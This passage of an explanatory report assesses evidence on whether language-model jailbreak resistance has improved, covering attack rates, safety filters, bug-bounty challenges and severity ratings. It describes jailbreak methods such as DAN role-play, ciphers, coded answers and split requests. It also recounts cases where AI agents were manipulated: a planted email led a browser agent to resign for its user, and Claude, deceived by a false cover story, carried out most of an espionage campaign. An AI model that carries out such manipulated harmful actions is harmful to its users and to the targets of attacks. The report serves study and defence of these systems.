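| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 8.7% |

Ford and colleagues count any harm as a successful attack. By that measure, the success rate rose from 19% to 27% between the two GPT models and from 9% to 19% between the two Claude models. It fell for Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen.

The rise for GPT is misleading. GPT-5 almost never refused flatly, but most of the responses that replaced those refusals were harmless, and the added harm was mild. Moderate or worse harm became slightly rarer, and extreme harm fell by almost three-quarters. OpenAI's switch from flat refusals to safe completion would produce this pattern. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to defend. It also refused less than its predecessor, but its share of moderate or worse harm rose, though extreme harm did not.

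Different people rated the answers in each phase, 17 in the first and 12 in the second. Raters disagreed most often over whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, which decides whether an attack counts as a success. A slightly stricter second group could therefore explain some of the rise. The age of the prompts can't explain it, because old prompts tend to make newer models look safer than they are.

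The change for GPT came entirely from image prompts. Their success rate rose from 9% to 27%, while the rate for text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%, so testing text alone would have shown an improvement in safety.

### Where the gains are

The gains are largest for technical help with dangerous projects. Franco's two attack methods, taken together, achieved 9.2% of cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. On child safety, their success rate fell from 10.8% for Opus 4.8 to about 5% for both Fable models. Mitra's search got harmful answers about cybercrime with 83.3% of its attacks on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4. On chemical and biological subjects, the rate fell from 15.7% to zero. The Security Institute's 40-fold gain also concerned biology.

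Harms that consist mainly of persuasive writing have been harder to reduce. Misinformation attacks worked 52.8% of the time on Gemma 4, and misinformation was the only area where Fable 5 did worst of the three Claude models, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Persuasion succeeded on 0.5% of criminal and economic aims against Fable 5 and on 15.7% against Fable 5.1. These subjects have many legitimate uses, so a developer can't restrict them as strictly as help with a pathogen. An answer about manipulation is usually less dangerous than one about a biological weapon, so an overall success rate that counts them equally can rise while the worst risks fall.

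Results also vary by developer. In Ford's study, Pixtral and Qwen improved from a poor starting point, but 43.4% of the ratings for Pixtral Large were still for moderate harm or worse. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had much lower rates in both phases and didn't improve consistently. A company that builds a product on one of these models can't assume that an updated version will be as safe as the one it tested.

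The best-defended models have improved most against attackers who copy old tricks. Attackers using automated tools still achieve a minority of their aims, and a skilled team can still find a universal jailbreak in less than a day. Attackers can also choose which model to target. A person whom Claude refuses may try Grok, or download a model with public weights and cheaply remove its refusals. Gemma 4's better training offers little protection against such removal.

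The Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The length of the delay depends on how soon less protected models gain the same ability. In December 2025, the Institute estimated that models with public weights were four to eight months behind the leading closed models.

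## How much of the protection comes from filters

The UK AI Security Institute attacked whole products, so the rise in the time it needed to jailbreak them, from 10 minutes to seven hours, could reflect better models, better filters or both. A developer can make a chatbot much safer to use without changing the trained model.

### The layers around a model

Many products start with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model processes before the user's first message. The model then answers or declines according to its training. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also uses a fast classifier that scans every conversation for content about biology or cybersecurity. If it finds either, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while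 a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

Other layers deal with the account instead of the message. If an account repeatedly sets off the monitors, OpenAI may watch it more closely, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI also gives vetted users wider access. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real, but 92% when the user had "Daybreak Blue" access, which is meant for people who defend computer systems.

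A test of the finished product can't show whether the model or the filter has improved. Suppose a model fails on 40% of attacks and a filter catches three-quarters of those failures, so 10% of attacks succeed. Halving the model's failures would cut that to 5%, but so would halving the share that the filter misses.

### From written rules to filters

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's shorter public account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

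A model without refusal training then writes questions on all these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have the model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They mix in ordinary questions so that the filters don't learn to block everything.

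The researchers use these examples to train two more language models as filters. The input filter checks the user's message and blocks it if it seems harmful or if the user tries to set up a code that would disguise the answer. After each token the chatbot writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

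### The same chatbot with and without filters

Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The model was the same in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the filters, which stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's training did not stop.

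Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without refusal training, so the 86% means that refusal training stopped only about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The filters refused over 95% of attacks that used techniques missing from their training data. However, the researchers used their jailbreak dataset to choose the filters' thresholds, so the test was not completely independent.

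A second experiment added the layers one at a time and tested them on a random sample of prompts from a competition in which people had attacked an earlier, stricter version of the filters. A model without refusal training gave harmful help on about 16% of these prompts, and refusal training lowered that to 14%. Adding an input filter lowered it to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low because many attackers, trying to get past the filters, had reworded their questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the same thing.

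Testers can easily misjudge a layer's contribution because it depends on the order in which they add the layers. If refusal training and a filter would each stop 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, whichever comes first stops 90 attacks in 100 and the other stops nine of the remaining ten. Sharma and colleagues added refusal training first, which favours it, and it still contributed little. They tested one company's 2024 model on a narrow range of dangerous subjects, so their result is a poor guide to what refusal training achieves now.

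The stricter filters also made the product refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's consumer site, and few people would use a chatbot that refused so often. The filters were clearly distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because blocking that share at random would have cut the attackers' success rate only from 14% to about 8%. The version that Anthropic tested on the 10,000 prompts was far more selective. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. It also increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

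### People against the filters

In the competition, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the stricter version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. In nine of the 113 reports, participants got answers to more than six questions, counting any answer with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

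A programming error helped the attacker in one report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output filter correctly flagged the answers, but the system still showed up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

Anthropic opened a more selective version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to do so with a single, universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals.

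Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them once it noticed a successful method. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, which shows that the filters could delay skilled attackers but not reliably stop them.

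### The second version of the filters

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its testers on to the filters protecting Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the original design. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through harmless text for the chatbot to reassemble. They could also ask for an answer in coded language, which appeared harmless when the output filter checked it without the question.

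Such disguises make the chatbot's answers worse. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. This makes them less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The new filters judge each answer together with the question. To reduce computing, a probe first screens all traffic, using a simple formula to estimate harm from the chatbot's internal activity. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the original design. The fortyfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to an intermediate version that used more computing than the original.

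In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore did not come from the new design.

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, an attack that worked on more than five of eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design. The new rate is less than a third of the old one, but a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally strong. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the new system. The paid testers hadn't found one for an intermediate version either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated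 tools.

These tests show very little about the chatbots behind the filters. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on different Claude models, and argued that the difference in models hardly mattered because the filters largely determine how robust the whole system is. Anthropic made a similar assumption when it tested the safeguards on an early version of Claude Opus 5, saying that safeguards generally work the same way from one version of a model to the next.

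### Tests with the filters off

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without its production safeguards, so filters can't explain why Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. Some of that gap probably exists because OpenAI's attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99%). The test can't show whether the model or the filters became stricter. Without filters, Astra refused at least 97% of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks, which suggests that the choice of requests can affect a score more than whether the filters are on.

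### What a system prompt can do

A system prompt changes a model's behaviour without training. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the API without a system prompt, and also ran the tests with the prompt from its consumer site, claude.ai. It used no filters in either case.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
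| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Appropriate conversations, child safety | 86% | 99% |
| Appropriate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |

The failure rate on harmful requests fell by 60%, while needless refusals became five times as common but stayed rare. Reasoning may explain some of the change, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while the API results include tests without reasoning. But Anthropic credits the prompt, which it had revised before release to correct faults its experts had noticed. The revised prompt includes an instruction not to name methods of suicide or self-harm.

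A good prompt can also hide a weakness in the model. In conversations about child safety, Opus 5 had the lowest score of the five models Anthropic compared on the API, and the highest of the four available on claude.ai. The margins of error overlap, so neither ranking is certain, but someone who saw only the claude.ai scores would not suspect a problem. A company that uses Opus 5 through the API has to write its own safety instructions to get a similar benefit.

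### Whether filters count as evidence for training

In one sense, the protection from filters shows that training can reduce the failures of language models, because the filters are trained language models too. Anthropic made them by further training Claude models, and they blocked most disguises that were missing from their training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that the filters generally improved with larger models, more data and more kinds of disguise. This is good evidence that training can teach a language model to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

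A filter's task is easier than a chatbot's, however, because a filter only has to classify text. It does not have to balance helping against refusing, the conflict that jailbreaks exploit. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4's internal activity worked almost as well as a separate classifier, so that activity must contain a lot of information about whether an exchange is harmful. This suggests that recognising harm is often not the chatbot's main difficulty. Klerings and colleagues similarly found that models could detect harm in requests they had failed to refuse because of the grammar.

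Developers can also update filters quickly. Anthropic can add a rule to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filter without changing the chatbot. This helps once an attack is known, but not against the first people to use it.

A filter doesn't change the chatbot's own tendencies, which matter whenever the filter is missing or doesn't apply. Someone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the developer's filters. A filter for chemical weapons doesn't protect a user with an eating disorder, who depends on the model's training and the system prompt. Filters show that training can make AI products safer, but only tests without filters can show whether chatbots themselves have become better at refusing.

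The table shows what each main result measures. Several large improvements appear in tests of the model alone, so filters can't explain all the progress since 2022.

| Result | What it measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful | Model alone | The two models differ only in fine-tuning |
| Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model alone | No filters |
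| The same jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time with filters | Whole product | Filters on, same chatbot |
| Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% | Model alone | No production safeguards |
| Opus 5 answered 96.34% of harmful requests safely on the API | Model alone | No filters or system prompt |
| Opus 5 answered 98.54% safely on claude.ai | Model and system prompt | No filters |
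| Gray Swan's injections beat Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, Opus 4.8 5.5% | Model alone | No additional safeguards |
| Gray Swan's injections beat Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% | Unclear | OpenAI describes the Astra it tested as "safeguards-enabled" |
| Attack searches succeeded 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4, 33.7% on Gemma 3 | Model alone | Public weights, no company filters |
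| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Whole product | Experts attacked complete systems |
| A universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5, over $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole product | Filters on |
| SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.2% | Whole product | Safeguards on |
| Tree search succeeded for 5.02% of aims on Fable 5, 8.52% on Opus 4.8 | Unclear | A filter may have caused some of Fable 5's blank replies |
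| Unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse across 25 models | Unclear | Some providers' default settings may include filters |

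## Patched attacks and misuse in real use

Chatbots have improved in tests, even with filters off, but it is harder to tell whether people now get less forbidden help in practice. The evidence on real use consists of old attacks replayed on newer versions, developers' accounts of their fixes, and detected cases of misuse.

### The first public jailbreaks

Users began sharing ways around ChatGPT's refusals as soon as OpenAI released it. Many of these methods relied on role-play. In the best known, DAN (short for "do anything now"), users asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

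For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on theirs for more than 100 days, and the most active account posted 36 jailbreaks over about eight months. The jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models, which suggests that users were adapting to the updates.

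The researchers took 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families and combined each with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked every question five times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, answered in 68.5% of attempts, compared with 41.0% without a jailbreak. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the questions included political lobbying and legal advice, which the model usually gave anyway. On illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the best of them worked every time.

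### What the 2023 updates changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer directly and asked each one plainly, then again inside the role-play jailbreak with the most votes on a site that collected jailbreaks. The table shows how often each model gave a direct answer.

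| Model and question | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The June version of GPT-4 was much harder to jailbreak this way, while GPT-3.5 had hardly changed. GPT-3.5 answered six more plain questions out of 100 than before, a difference small enough to be chance.

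GPT-4 had also become more reluctant in general. It answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1% in June, and it followed simple formatting instructions less reliably. A model that follows instructions less readily may also be harder to get to play a role, so some of the fall from 78% to 31% may not have come from better recognition of harm.

Shen and colleagues repeated their own test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of attempts that drew an answer.

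| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best of the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update made almost no difference here either, but by November the average success rate had fallen by 85%. The model answered forbidden requests without a jailbreak as often as before, so it had not become better at recognising them. But it refused harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, when the researchers combined them with the failed jailbreaks. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreaks. It could have been a filter or a result of training.

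Small changes in wording weakened this protection. After the researchers altered about a tenth of the words, the best jailbreak succeeded 85.7% of the time. They typically needed fewer than ten rewordings of a jailbreak to improve on its original success rate. But across all 55 jailbreaks, the average success rate rose only to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method of rewording. That is far below March's 68.5%, so the patch gave some protection against variants as well as exact copies. The comparison somewhat favours the November version, because people had written many of the jailbreaks for its predecessors.

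DAN and its close variants stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues think may be a result of OpenAI's patches. By 2026, stock role-play and some other old disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Patching has therefore made some once-popular attacks nearly useless, at least against well-defended models. But people who used those attacks could switch to newer jailbreaks, and two of the 11 largest jailbreak families first appeared in late May 2023 or later.

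Updates can also change a chatbot's behaviour without outsiders knowing, because developers can release a new version under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A safety score from a model's release may therefore not describe the version people are using a few months later.

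### Repairing Atlas before an attack

In December 2025, OpenAI described one repair to its Atlas browser agent, from finding the flaw to releasing the fix. The company's automated attacker searched for prompt injections that led the agent through long sequences of harmful actions, sometimes hundreds of steps. It had an advantage over a real attacker because it could read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

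The attacker found a new class of successful injections. One of its attacks was the planted email that made the agent resign on its user's behalf. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released it to all Atlas users.

In 2023, jailbreaks circulated for months before OpenAI blocked them, and one of the most effective stayed online for more than 240 days. With its Atlas browser, OpenAI set out to find and fix weaknesses before outsiders used them. This is a better approach, especially for a product that can send email or move money on a user's behalf.

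But OpenAI didn't publish the attack success rate before and after this update, though it later did so for some attacks by GPT‑Red, a newer automated attacker. OpenAI also changed the model and the other safeguards together, so readers can't tell how much the training contributed. No one can tell how many real attacks the update prevented either, because outsiders might never have found the same weakness.

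OpenAI does not expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. Its stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it didn't need, to check purchases and emails before approving them, and to avoid giving it broad instructions. These precautions limit what an attack can achieve if the model's training fails to stop it.

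### Claude in an espionage campaign

Anthropic has documented a case in which attackers got past its safeguards and did damage. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and traced to a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It breached a small number of them, as Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

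The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

This deception is harder to train against than a change of grammar. Security firms break into computer systems with the owners' permission, and many of the steps are the same as in a crime. In its later guidance for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation. A model can look for signs that a user is lying, but it usually can't verify a contract or an identity from a conversation. Anthropic therefore decided to block such work on Fable 5, even for honest security testers, until it had better ways to restrict access to users it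 could trust.

The GTG-1002 campaign shows that a model with extensive safety training could still do most of the work in a serious attack. It doesn't show whether Claude had become easier or harder to misuse, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar attempts failed. The main details come from Anthropic, which had reasons to play down the failure of its safeguards and to emphasise its success in detecting the campaign.

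### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A safeguard failure also led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, although researchers found this one. Amazon discovered that Fable 5 would help look for security flaws if someone presented the work as ordinary code repair, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. The US government responded by restricting exports of Fable 5 and the related Mythos model, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks.

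The seriousness of the failure is disputed. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Techzine, which admitted that it knew few specifics, agreed because less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. The export restriction suggests that the government saw a greater danger.

Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The repair was a new filter, which blocks more than 99% of attempts to use Amazon's method, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). That figure measures how well the filter blocks a known attack, so it isn't evidence about the model's own training.

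Anthropic also gave Fable 5's filters a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models. The filters block more requests that the company considers harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and this accounts for part of the product's improvement in safety.

### Why reported cases don't give a failure rate

People who find a working jailbreak have good reason to keep quiet about it. On Discord, some users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues could follow its first months only because they had access to the Discord community where it began. They could not count jailbreaks that people kept to themselves.

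Researchers who want to report a jailbreak may also struggle to do so. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report one. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many developers, says developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee they will act.

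Developers publish cases of misuse they detect. Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, with labels for 37 groups. These are only the groups that Anthropic noticed, and some may not have got past its safeguards. A longer list next year could mean more misuse, better detection or a report with a wider scope.

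Attackers can also switch to another model. If Anthropic detects less misuse, that may be partly because some of the people it turned away now use Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Others may be running an open-weight model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. Open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate, iAfrica reports.

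Growth in use complicates the picture further. The number of successful misuses a developer detects is

N × h × f × d

where N is the number of conversations, h is the share in which someone seeks forbidden help, f is the share of those in which the model gives it, and d is the share of these successes that the developer detects. Safety training is meant to lower f, but the public usually learns only about some of the cases counted in the total.

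Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month, someone seeks forbidden help in one conversation in 10,000, and the model gives it in 20% of those. The model then fails 2,000 times a month, and a developer that detects 10% of these failures records 200. Suppose use then grows tenfold, training cuts the failure rate to 4%, and detection improves to 25%. The model now fails 4,000 times a month, and the developer records 1,000 of these failures. The failure rate has fallen to one-fifth of what it was, but the model gives forbidden help in twice as many conversations and the developer records five times as many cases.

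These numbers are invented, because developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate a failure rate per conversation. Anthropic's second set of filters flagged 0.05% of requests during a month of real traffic, but a flag rate can't substitute for a failure rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the filters missed.

A developer could get closer by having people check a random sample of conversations. The sample would have to be huge, because in the second month of the example only about four conversations per million would contain successful misuse. The developer could instead check a smaller sample of suspicious conversations, but would then miss attacks that looked innocent.

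### A common scale for severity

Counting jailbreaks also gives a rude joke the same weight as a working cyberattack. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the first version of a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Kumari explains that it covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks.

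The framework resembles the scale that security teams use to rank software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework has four scores from 0 to 3, which combine into an overall rating from low to critical.

| What the score measures | Lowest score (0) | Highest score (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as much help as a model without safeguards |
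| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain matters most, so a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but ordinary security measures and usage policies should deal with it.

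A common scale could help settle disputes like the one over Fable 5. If weaker models could find the same flaws, Amazon's bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain. Anthropic proposed a similar rule in its draft scale shortly after Fable 5 returned, and the rule supports the company's view that the bypass was minor. Ratings would therefore be more credible if someone other than the affected developer assigned them.

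With the scale, a developer could also publicly report how many high-severity jailbreaks it had learned of and how easy they were to find, instead of only a total. Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which gives them a channel for comparing ratings. Neither the public reports nor the shared ratings would show how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use, and an overall rating doesn't show whether the model's training or a filter failed.

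The ratings would also be hard to use for tracking progress, because they depend on what else attackers can use at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a dangerous software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every security scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but the number rated severe could fall because attackers' other tools had improved, even if chatbots were no harder to break.

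For now, the framework is a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.
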